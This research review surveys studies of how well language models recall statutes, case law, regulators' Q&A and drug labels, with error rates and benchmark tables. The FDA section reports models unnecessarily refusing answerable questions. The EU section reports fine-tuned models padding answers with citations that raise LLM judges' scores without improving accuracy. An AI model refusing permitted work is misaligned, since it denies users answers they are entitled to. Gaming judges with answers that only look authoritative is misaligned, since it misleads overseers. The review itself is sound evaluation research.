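The closest direct evidence comes from German statutes. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 32 models could reproduce the exact wording of a provision from its name and number, such as section 154 of the code of administrative court procedure. It used the 100 provisions cited most often in a set of sample exam solutions, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the official text. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 both scored about 75. The best model with downloadable weights, a large one from the French company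 Mistral, scored 56, and half the models scored below 21.

These are among the best-known provisions in German public law. Students learn them, courts apply them, and textbooks and commentaries discuss them at length. If most models can't reproduce them, there is little reason to expect the same models to recall a circular that a few hundred people have read. The test is strict, since it gives a correct paraphrase only partial credit. It also can't separate encoding from recall, because the prompt gives the model only a number and almost none of the original context. Calderon's method, which would supply the first half of the provision and ask for the rest, might show that some of the low scores are failures of recall.

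The German study doesn't show recall rising with frequency either, because all its provisions are heavily cited and it doesn't count how often each one appears in any model's training data. Other legal results are consistent with an effect of frequency but also lack these counts. Badhe and colleagues report that models which do well on bar exam questions often hallucinate about local statutes, lower courts' procedural rules and rarely cited cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 67% of the models' mentions of precedents were hallucinated, compared with 15% of their mentions of laws. This could be because codes are reprinted and quoted far more often than most judgments, but precedents may also be harder to cite correctly.

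Additional training on legal text seems to help. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) tested models on factual questions about case law and legislation, and found that further training on legal documents, as in the model SaulLM, raised the share of correct answers among those given from 63% to 81%. The benefit may not extend much beyond the material covered. Zubaer and colleagues tested a model that its developers had adapted to German tax law, and it scored 14 on reciting public-law provisions (they tested it on 73 of the 100), no better than many general models. A bank that needs accurate answers about the PRA's rulebook would be unwise to rely on a model given extra training on court judgments.

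We found no equivalent of Kandpal's study for law or regulation, though one may exist. Such a study would count how often particular provisions appear in an open training dataset and compare those counts with how accurately a model trained on it answers questions about them. Without one, the link between frequency and recall for institutional documents is an extrapolation from trivia questions. Legal results point in the same direction but do not measure frequency.

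Kandpal's method wouldn't transfer easily because it uses an entity linker, which matches names to database entries. The Basel Committee has an entry, but "Rule 7.3" doesn't, and a search for the bare number would also find the Rule 7.3 of other rulebooks. Counting distinctive phrases is more promising. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on what language models report about themselves, used an index called infini-gram to count exact phrases in the Pile (383 billion tokens) and Dolma version 1.7 (2.6 trillion). A researcher could do the same with a characteristic phrase from each of a few thousand provisions, then question OLMo 2, an open model with a similar training mixture, about those provisions.

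The counts would be approximate. An exact search misses passages garbled by a PDF extractor, and it misses paraphrases, which may be where a model learned most of what it can recall about a rule. Dolma 1.7 also only approximates OLMo 2's training data. The study could still show whether recall of a provision begins to improve after five copies or after five hundred, and adding Calderon's passage-completion test would show how much of the remaining failure is due to poor recall.

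## Errors from memory about court cases and statutes

Several research teams have measured how often models err about court cases and statutes when they answer from memory. The law is well suited to such tests because courts and legislatures publish their texts, and anyone can look up a judgment or provision by its reference. In the United States, "347 U.S. 483" means page 483 of volume 347 of the *United States Reports*, where the school desegregation case *Brown v. Board of Education* begins. Databases record which court decided a case, who wrote the opinion and whether a later court overruled it, so a program can grade thousands of answers. The cases range from *Brown*, which many judgments, textbooks and newspapers mention, to trial court rulings that hardly anyone has cited.

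Few rulebooks come with a database that could be used to check a model's answers. Models probably recall rulebooks less well than famous cases and statutes, so a low error rate on well-known law is weak evidence that they are reliable on rulebooks. A high error rate suggests that they will do badly on rulebooks too.

### Questions about American cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts (district courts, courts of appeals and the Supreme Court) and put more than 800,000 queries to four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

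The queries covered 14 tasks. Four were meant to be easy: whether the case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion. Four required some knowledge of the text, such as whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, or the wording of any one sentence. The other six were about substance, including the facts, the central holding (the legal principle the case stands for) and whether one case agrees with another.

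Dahl and colleagues compared the models' answers with database records for nine tasks. The other five tasks had no answer key, so the researchers asked each question twice, on a setting that lets the answer vary, and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be right, but this check misses mistakes that a model repeats, so the error rates for these five tasks are minimums.

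On the nine tasks with a key, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. OpenAI, Google and Meta have long since replaced all four models, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but the detail still helps in reading later studies. These are some of GPT-4's error rates:

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
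| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is its central holding? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Averaged over the tasks with an answer key, all four models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. The first row exaggerates this pattern because the question included the citation, and "U.S." in a citation can only mean the Supreme Court, whereas there are 13 courts of appeals and 94 district courts to choose from. The second row shows the opposite pattern. Dahl and colleagues count "I don't know" as a non-error, so GPT-4 may have declined to answer more often when the case was obscure.

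When asked to quote a sentence from an appeals court opinion, GPT-3.5 had an error rate of zero, but it got every quotation wrong when the prompt began with three worked examples. The zero is probably also due to the model declining to answer. Dahl and colleagues report that abstentions were rare overall, but it is unlikely that GPT-3.5 could quote thousands of opinions from memory and then got every quotation wrong after seeing three examples.

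The 58% figure also depends on which cases were sampled. The sample was spread evenly over the years and, for courts below the Supreme Court, over regions too, so it includes many cases that few people would ask about. A lawyer asking about well-known precedents in 2023 would have seen fewer errors.

#### Prominence as a stand-in for training frequency

Dahl and colleagues looked at the level of the court, its region, the year of the decision and the prominence of the case, each of which might be related to how often a case appeared in training data. They did not measure that frequency itself.

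A case's prominence is the best substitute for a count of its mentions in the training data. The study measured the prominence of Supreme Court cases with PageRank, which scores a case by the citations it receives and gives more weight to citations from much-cited cases. American judgments are in the public domain, and developers are known to have trained models on them, so each later judgment that cites a case probably adds another mention of it to the training data. The models made fewer errors on more prominent cases, and for every model except Llama 2 the error rate fell steeply above the 90th percentile of prominence. This is roughly what one would expect if models recall frequently mentioned cases better, because a small share of cases attracts most of the citations. But PageRank isn't a count of mentions, and it leaves out newspapers, textbooks and websites.

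A court's region is a weaker guide to the models' accuracy. The models did best on the appeals courts that cover California, New York, Pennsylvania and New England, which fits the idea that they do better on prominent courts. But they did worst on the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally regard as the most influential. That court hears many challenges to federal agencies' rules, which makes it the appeals court most relevant to regulation. Dahl and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and don't explain it.

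Errors were most common for the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. Several factors vary with a case's year. For example, a recent case has had little time to collect citations and may also postdate the model's training data. Whatever the cause, models may also make more errors on new regulations, which matters because a compliance officer normally needs the latest version of a rule.

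#### Questions with a false premise

Dahl and colleagues also asked about things that never happened. In one test they asked about a judge's dissent in a case where the judge had not dissented, and in another they asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a case that it has never overruled. They counted any answer that accepted the false premise as an error.

GPT-4 went along with the invented dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and supplied a year for 53% of the invented overrulings. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise. Llama 2 accepted almost none, but often only because it denied that the case or the judge existed. (With worked examples in the prompt, it denied the existence of all 15,000 real cases.)

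A user who asks when a regulator withdrew a guidance note that is still in force makes the same kind of mistake. The user may not realize this, and an answer with a plausible date will seem to confirm that the note was withdrawn.

### The same problem in three cities

People with a legal problem usually start from what happened to them rather than the name of a case. For *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems from Reddit posts about housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They removed clues to the location and asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to solve each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to name a law, give the exact provision and summarise it. Two qualified lawyers on the team then looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries.

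Errors appeared in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. These figures include minor slips, such as an answer that correctly stated that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). Major errors appeared in 24%, 37% and 46% of the answers, respectively.

These rates understate how often Gemini was wrong when it cited a law. In a quarter of cases it replied that no written law applied, and Curran and colleagues include those replies in the total but don't count them as errors. Gemini's error rate is 53% overall but 71% among answers that cited a law. GPT-4o and Claude seldom replied that no written law applied, so their rates stay at about 54% and 56%.

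Curran and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that error rates may differ between places because the law of some places appears more often in training data. California has about 39 million people and the Australian state of New South Wales about 8 million, so there is probably more online text about Californian law. They point to two statutes that the models often cited for Sydney. Answers citing the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia, were wrong 39% of the time. Answers citing the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, were wrong every time.

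Each figure in this contrast covers only about 30 answers, and the two acts cover different subjects. Housing was the hardest topic in all three cities, and employment was the easiest on average. On employment, the models did about as well for Sydney (41% wrong) as for Los Angeles (43%). California also puts much of its law into a few large codes. Answers for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London, so a model has fewer Californian laws to learn, and each one probably appears more often in its training data.

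Curran and colleagues had each model answer ten times and graded the most frequent answer. Answers that recurred more often were less likely to be wrong, with a rank correlation of −0.89 across the ten levels of agreement. Dahl's team also used agreement among ten repeated answers as a measure of confidence and found it consistently too high, by an average of 19 percentage points for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. Repeating a question can help identify doubtful answers, but a model can give the same wrong answer many times.

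### Eight generations of ChatGPT

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models make fewer such errors. They used eight models that had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They collected real court filings that contained AI-generated errors, worked out what prompts might have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. Each prompt set out the facts and asked for a legal document that cited relevant cases.

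The documents contained more than 8,000 citations, which Liu and colleagues checked in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the case name and the volume and page number belonged to different cases. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

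Small error rates add up over a long document. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-4o's rate, and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. The newer models also tend to cite more cases per document.

Newer models also cite less famous cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations, while the median for GPT-4o fell to 105. Obscure cases are harder to recall, but that can't fully explain why GPT-5.1 erred more, because GPT-4o cited the least famous cases of any model in the series and had the lowest error rate.

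Recent models know a good deal of American case law. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a judgment and asked them to choose which of five holdings belonged to the case that the passage cited. When Demir removed the passage and left only the citation, the strongest models still picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. They would probably get fewer right without a list to choose from.

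### Thai law in 2026

The most recent large test covers Thai law, which is presumably much rarer in training data than American law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) uses decisions of three Thai courts from between 1949 and 2026. Claude Opus 5 picked out difficult decisions in which the court had applied at least three statutory provisions. Claude Fable 5 then turned each decision into a statement of facts and a set of questions, and copied the court's verdict and reasoning word for word as the model answer. Human annotators checked every item against the original decision.

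The benchmark has 1,670 items in 17 fields, from family law to public contracts. Each item gives the date of the decision, because courts apply the law in force at the time and many of the provisions have since changed. The team tested 33 models on 500 unpublished items, so developers can't train on the questions, but they may well have trained on the underlying decisions, which are public.

In the memory-only test, a model received only the question and the date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues looked up every section the model cited in a database of 106,041 sections of Thai law. They counted a citation as invented if the law or the cited section did not exist. They also graded each answer from 0 to 10 on the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination, taking the middle score from three LLM judges. An answer with the wrong verdict could not score above 4. For comparison, they ran the models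 again with a prompt that included the sections the court had relied on.

| Model | Invented citations, from memory | Score from memory | Score with the court's sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 7.40 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% | 5.36 | 6.21 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% | 2.91 | 6.48 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 3.08 | 5.89 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% | 1.23 | 2.78 |

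Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory, and all of them existed. Claude Fable 5.2 and three Gemini 4 models together invented nine out of about 17,000. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. All of these models are proprietary, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is also proprietary, but it invented one citation in nine.

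The models invented 19,815 citations. Of these, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and the other 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law. Most of the invented laws came from two small models, Nemotron 3 Nano and its Omni version, so the totals reflect how those two models fail more than how models generally do. Searching for the law's title would have caught more than four-fifths of the invented citations.

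Among the leading models, quality scores vary much more than rates of invention. GPT-6.1 Terra invented almost nothing and still scored two points less than Claude Fable 5.1. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compare a model's citations with the court's using citation F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's cited sections that the court relied on with the share of the court's sections that the model cited. No model scored above 0.60 from memory. Even models that cited only real sections often missed some that the court had relied on, or cited others that it had not.

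Giving the models the right sections raised every score in the table, but by very different amounts. GLM 5.3 Flash gained almost three points, which suggests that poor recall was a large part of its problem. Claude Fable 5.1 gained only 0.64 and still fell short of full marks, so most of what it lost must have come from applying the law to the facts. (The top scores need some caution, since Claude models helped to write the items and another Claude model was one of the three judges. The count of invented sections is a database lookup and doesn't have this problem.)

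Extra training on legal text hardly improved recall. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a version of GLM 5.3 Flash with further legal training, invented somewhat fewer citations than the original but scored slightly lower when answering from memory. A Nemotron model trained on Thai legal text scored within 0.05 points of the model it came from. By contrast, SaulLM showed a gain on factual questions about case law and legislation.

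The near-zero rates don't apply directly to regulators' documents. The right answers draw on only 3,006 of the 106,041 sections in the database, each of which mattered in a difficult case before a high court. The count of invented citations also leaves out ministerial regulations, the closest Thai equivalent of a regulator's rules, because the database can't be used to check whether they exist. A model could therefore have invented any number of them without affecting its rate.

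### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Models | Task | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Four from 2023 | Answer a question about a given case | A wrong answer | 58–88% |
| Curran and colleagues | Three from late 2024 | Find and summarise a law that fits a problem | A wrong summary or subsection | 45–61% |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight from late 2023 to late 2025 | Draft a court document with citations | A case that doesn't exist, or a name that doesn't match the reference | 1–25% |
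| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 33, tested in 2026 | Decide a Thai case from memory | A law or section that doesn't exist | 0–53% |

The tasks in the table differ far more than the models do, so the fall in error rates from 58% to zero is not a record of progress. The GPT-4 that answered 58% of Dahl's questions wrongly and the GPT-4o that got 1.23% of its citations wrong came out less than a year apart. Dahl's team chose the case, usually an obscure one, and the model had to know something about it, whereas a model drafting a brief can choose cases it knows. Most compliance questions are more like Dahl's, since the facts determine which rule applies, however obscure it is.

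The reported error rate depends just as much on what counts as an error. Curran and colleagues found something wrong with 54% of their 900 answers, but only 0.5% named a law that doesn't exist.

A model can cite a real, relevant rule and still give the wrong answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a 30-day limit, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "yes, 30 days" citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A) would pass a check for invented citations, but the person might give up on day 31 with about a month left to appeal.

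Errors of this kind are common in practice. Demir cites a public database that had recorded 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Neither Liu's count nor the Thai one would include such a citation. Legal research tools that search a database before answering also make this error.

The effects of language and model size are harder to separate, because the highest rates of invention in the Thai test came from small models and the test doesn't show how much better they would do on American law. The effect of newer models would be easier to isolate. Dahl and colleagues have published their questions and answers, so anyone could ask a 2026 model the same questions and compare the results with GPT-4's.

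## Accuracy on regulators' rules and guidance

Testing models on regulators' own documents requires a trusted answer to each question, and few regulators publish such answers. The European Banking Authority (EBA) does so in its Single Rulebook Q&A, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) runs a similar service. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grades language models against the official answers to 2,138 questions from the two services (1,868 from the EBA and 270 from ESMA).

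### The questions

Anyone can submit a question to either authority. According to the EBA's *Single Rulebook Q&A*, the authority aims to reply within nine months and sends questions that require interpreting the law to the European Commission, which prepares the answer. Since 2022 the EBA has prioritized questions that matter to many firms and need clarification. ESMA's answers, like the EBA's, are not binding, but supervisors watch them closely, according to ESMA's *New Q&A tool launched* (2017).

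These questions are harder than most of what a compliance officer looks up, because people tend to write to a regulator after reading the rule and finding it unclear. For example, an EU regulation requires ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, to have a "defined ranking system". In a question on ESMA's site from May 2026, someone asks what would demonstrate that a rating has one. A model that fails on this kind of question might still find a notification deadline easily.

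Rakhmasari and colleagues put the questions to Llama 3.3, from Meta, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions. Both models have 70 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The test was closed-book, so the models had to answer without the text of the law, but the prompt named the legal act, the topic and the exact subject, and included the background that the person asking had supplied. The prompt also required the models to cite a specific provision for every substantive claim, and to write "no specific provision identified" where they could not.

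The background that a person submits with a question can help a model or mislead it. One person asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) about pay-by-invoice purchases, where a payment firm pays the shop immediately and bills the customer later. The person wanted to know whether the firm must apply strong customer authentication, the identity check that EU law requires for most electronic payments. In the background, which the EBA published with its answer, the person argued that it must and cited the same annex that the EBA relied on. Someone else asked whether firms could round euro thresholds to convenient amounts in other currencies, and argued that they could. The EBA was stricter, allowing a firm to round only to an amount that is unlikely to breach the euro limit. A model that agreed with the person asking would do well on the first question and poorly on the second.

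### On topic but inaccurate

Three LLM judges compared each answer with the official one. They were also open-weight models, but from other developers: Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen 3.5 (27 billion) and GLM 4.7 Flash. They gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, topic coherence (whether the answer stays on the subject) and citation quality. These are the averages across the judges:

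| Model and source of questions | Accuracy | Completeness | Topic coherence | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, EBA | 2.40 | 2.32 | 4.57 | 3.29 |
| Apertus, EBA | 2.13 | 2.12 | 4.38 | 2.89 |
| Llama 3.3, ESMA | 2.27 | 2.11 | 4.47 | 3.14 |
| Apertus, ESMA | 1.94 | 1.86 | 4.12 | 2.48 |

On the accuracy scale, a 3 means one substantive claim is wrong or unsupported. A 2 means the answer has several substantive errors and a partly incorrect conclusion, and a 1 means the conclusion is made up or contradicts the official answer. Since the lowest score is 1, an average of 2.4 is only about a third of the way up the scale. The average doesn't show how many answers were right, because uniformly poor answers and a mix of excellent and terrible ones could both produce a 2.4.

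The high scores for topic coherence are unsurprising, because the prompt told the models what the topic was. Readers without the rulebook have little to judge an answer by except its fluency and relevance, so an answer that uses the correct terms, discusses the correct directive and stays on the subject will look competent to them. Judging by these scores, such an answer will often contain several substantive errors. The judges did not score fluency itself.

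The accuracy scores are more trustworthy than the citation scores because the judges agreed on them fairly well. Rakhmasari and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On accuracy, alpha was between 0.68 and 0.78 for every pair of judges. On citation quality, it was 0.41 for Gemma and GLM, 0.35 for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.014 for Qwen and GLM.

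Rakhmasari and colleagues infer that Qwen and GLM applied different standards for what counts as a correct citation. Some of the disagreement is probably because one judge was stricter than the other. But agreement between the two is still poor, at 0.24, when measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, which is less sensitive to one judge marking consistently lower than another.

### Citation F1

Rakhmasari and colleagues therefore added citation F1, the measure used in the Thai study, which needs no judge. A program extracts the provisions cited in the model's answer and in the official answer, and compares the two lists. Precision, P, is the share of the model's citations that also appear in the official answer. Recall, R, is the share of the official answer's citations that the model also gave. The formula is:

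$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The score is high only if both P and R are high. The program can count a match when the model cites the right law or, more strictly, only when it cites the right article of that law.

The official answer on pay-by-invoice cites three provisions of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if one counts paragraphs separately and leaves out the annex: Articles 97(1)(b), 4(5) and 4(3). Three possible answers would score as follows:

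| What the answer cites | P | R | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 97(1)(b) only | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Article 97(1)(b) and four provisions that the official answer does not cite | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| All three provisions and two others | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0.75 |

The second answer contains the same correct citation as the first, but its four other citations halve its score. The third answer also has five citations and gets the highest score, so the formula doesn't lower an answer's score just because it has many citations.

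This example shows two weaknesses in the formula. The question mentions Article 97(1)(b), so a model can score 0.50 just by repeating it. The formula also treats an invented article the same as a real, relevant one that the official answer does not mention.

### Training a small model on better answers

Rakhmasari and colleagues then tried to improve a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using pairs of better and worse answers. They kept the questions on which all three judges preferred the same large model's answer and at least one judge preferred it by 1.5 points or more, which left 359 pairs.

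They then added four kinds of errors to the worse answers. They replaced the cited law with a different one, or the cited article with another from the same law. They also cited regulations that don't exist, such as Article 731 of "Regulation (EU) No 9138/2039", and invented rules, such as an exemption for branches with fewer than 50 employees.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the better answer in each pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Rakhmasari and colleagues also tried two variants of DPO. Dr. DPO is meant to tolerate some mislabelled pairs, and group robust preference optimization (GRPO) gives more weight to groups of examples where the model does badly. They tested every version on 100 questions kept out of the training data.

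| Version of Llama 3.2 | Judges' overall score | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.959 | 0.245 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.281 | 0.181 | 5.11 | 300 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 0.229 | 1.59 | 237 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 0.223 | 1.93 | 223 |
| GRPO | 2.056 | 0.229 | 1.79 | 200 |

The judges preferred the supervised fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's on 68% of the questions, compared with about half for the other methods. But the fine-tuned model's citation F1 was the lowest of all, and its answers contained roughly three times as many citations as those of the other trained versions.

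Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy score the judges gave by only 0.02 points, to 1.59. Almost all of the overall improvement came from topic coherence (up 0.53), citation quality (up 0.42) and completeness (up 0.31). Someone who saw only the overall average would therefore think the model had become better at regulation, when mostly its answers had come to look more like regulatory answers.

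A likely reason is that the large models had been told to cite a provision for every claim. A small model trained to imitate 359 examples of their answers can learn the habit of citing much more easily than the contents of EU financial law. DPO and its variants may have avoided some of this problem because many of the rejected answers contained bad citations, so the model also learned what to avoid.

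The better answers may also have contained errors. The paper's main text says the large models wrote them, but an appendix attributes them to the regulator and gives as an example the answer to the question about rounding euro thresholds. That answer cites Article 28(3) of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which was adopted four years after the question was submitted. The EBA's real answer cites Articles 11, 16 and 18 of a different regulation. A model probably copied Article 28(3) from the prompt, which used it to show the right citation format. One example doesn't show how common this was, but training on such answers would teach a model to cite the wrong law.

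### Why the judges missed the bad citations

The judges saw the official answer but not the law. When a model cited an article that the official answer didn't mention, a judge could only guess whether the article existed and supported the claim. The judge could easily see how specific the citation was, and a full reference with the regulation's number earned more credit under the scoring instructions than "Article 5" alone. Judges also had to treat unsupported article references as accuracy errors, but they could deduct points for accuracy and still give a high score for citation quality.

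On the pay-by-invoice question, the model wrote 415 words with seven citations after supervised fine-tuning. It first reversed the rule, saying it applies only when no credit line covers the funds. It then said the law does not address the question, and finally concluded tentatively that authentication "should be applied". The GRPO version answered correctly in 24 words with one citation, but the judges gave it a lower score for citation quality.

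Other studies support the general concern but disagree about what LLM judges reward. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions and separated the effect of citations from that of length and content. Four LLM judges were 5 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to choose an answer if its citations were one standard deviation more varied, compared with 1.8 points for human experts. More citations made no significant difference to two judges and made the other two less likely to choose an answer, in one case by 13 points.

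So the judges of the EU answers may have responded more to the variety of the citations, or to the greater length of the answers, than to the number of citations. Rakhmasari and colleagues did not separate these effects. Their data fit their explanation that judges take a dense list of references as a sign of grounding, but also fit explanations based on variety or length.

References can also sway a model by lending authority to a claim. According to the literature review in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), appeals to authority raise LLM judges' scores even when the prompt warns against them. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Both kinds of citation made the models err more often, although the effect was smaller for legal claims than for general-knowledge claims.

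A judge can also mark down a bad answer for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models acting as reviewers notice that an answer relies on a clause that is no longer in force. A Qwen model seemed to catch 62% of these answers and a Gemma model 76%. When the reviewer also had to give the right reason, the rates fell to 33% and 24%. (These figures are approximate, since the automatic scoring matched a human check on only 35 of 50 replies.)

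Irrelevant citations can also mislead human readers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes by people who compared answers from chatbots that can search the web. People preferred answers with more citations. In a smaller sample where the researchers checked the sources, irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). In *SciArena* (2025), a similar comparison for scientific questions, the voters were themselves researchers, and they clearly preferred citations that supported the text. They may have known the literature well enough to judge the citations, which a compliance officer reading about an unfamiliar rule usually can't do.

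### How far the European results extend

Training with DPO only on answers with a swapped law gave a citation F1 of 0.251, compared with 0.245 for the original model. With only 100 test questions, this difference could easily be chance. The fall to 0.181 after supervised fine-tuning is larger, equivalent to about six of the 100 answers going from a perfect score to zero.

Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that most of the additional citations were hallucinated, but citation F1 can't establish that, because an official answer cites the provisions its author needed to explain the point, and these may be only some of the valid ones. Someone would have to look the citations up in the law to find out how many were fabricated. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reduced the problem in their Thai benchmark by ignoring any provision that the court had cited only as background, so citing it doesn't affect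 a model's score.

LLM judges have the same difficulty with short official answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) studied questions about Korean statutes. Its LLM judge agreed with human graders 88% of the time but tended to mark down answers that were more specific than the official one.

The EBA also doesn't systematically review the official answers when the law changes. Some may therefore be out of date, and the judges may have penalised models for describing the current rule.

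The biggest limitation is the choice of models. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable, but nobody seems to have published their results on the EBA and ESMA questions. Several of them invented almost no citations in the Thai study, so they would probably cite EU law much more accurately than Llama did. It is harder to say whether they would reach the regulator's conclusion on questions the regulator considered unclear.

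Researchers have built other tests from regulatory texts, including the Abu Dhabi rulebooks and, in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), the EU's AI Act. One that covers larger models is Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, who used 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators. The task was to detect whether a customer's message or a chatbot's reply breaks financial rules, and experts labelled 1,020 examples. The best general model, a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, had an F1 of 79 out of 100 on messages and 64 on replies, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. (This F1 combines precision and recall in detecting violations and has nothing to do with citations.)

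Dou and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters for the purpose, and it reached 90 and 85. Further training helped much more here than on the EU questions, but the comparison is uneven because Dou and colleagues had almost half a million training examples and their model only had to recognise violations, whereas the EU questions required a model to recall and explain provisions.

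### Drug labels at the US regulator

The closest test of recent commercial models on a regulator's everyday material comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before the FDA approves a generic drug, its assessors compare the application with the approved original. As part of this, they answer precise questions from the original's label, a long technical document on doses, risks and how the body absorbs the drug. Manufacturers write the labels and the FDA approves them, so they are not regulators' rules, but assessors have to read them just as closely.

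Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA staff to build *FDARxBench*, a set of 17,223 questions based on 700 labels. Of these, 9,888 are factual questions that can be answered from a single section, and 3,400 require two sections. The other 3,935 are about something that isn't in the label, so the right response is to decline.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote most of the questions and reference answers. Three FDA reviewers rated 50 of the questions for relevance, and a language model then screened the rest. For example, a question about how food affects the absorption of the painkiller Zorvolex counted as relevant, but one about whether the drug causes cancer in mice did not, because it has little bearing on how people use the drug.

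Ten models answered from memory, with the whole label, and with only the passages behind the question. An LLM judge compared their answers with the reference answers. These are the percentages it marked correct for five of the models:

| Model | Factual: memory | Factual: whole label | Factual: right passages | Two sections: memory | Two sections: whole label | Two sections: right passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
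| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.9 | 56.2 | 79.4 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 54.1 | 81.7 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3 | 54.6 | 81.0 | 51.5 | 46.1 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 44.2 | 45.6 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | 52.6 | 79.7 | 39.3 | 42.2 | 68.0 |

From memory, even the best model answered little more than a third of the factual questions correctly. Giving models the whole label helped a good deal, but giving them only the relevant passages from it helped far more. Labels average about 7,700 tokens, which is short for current models, but accuracy on factual questions fell as labels got longer (rank correlation −0.57).

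On questions that need two sections of the label, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse when given the whole label than when answering from memory. Unnecessary refusals probably explain much of this. GPT-5.1 declined to answer 31% of these questions and GPT-5.2 declined 37%, even though the label contained the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly declined only 17%, but it answered 23% of the questions whose answers were not in the label, compared with about 1% for the two GPT models.

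The scores are probably too low. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did about as well as GPT-5.2 when given the label, which suggests that the test is poor at distinguishing better answers. Each reference answer comes from one or two passages, so the judge may reject a fuller answer that is also correct. In a check of 19 factual answers, human annotators accepted 12. The judge accepted eight of those 12 and none of the other seven.

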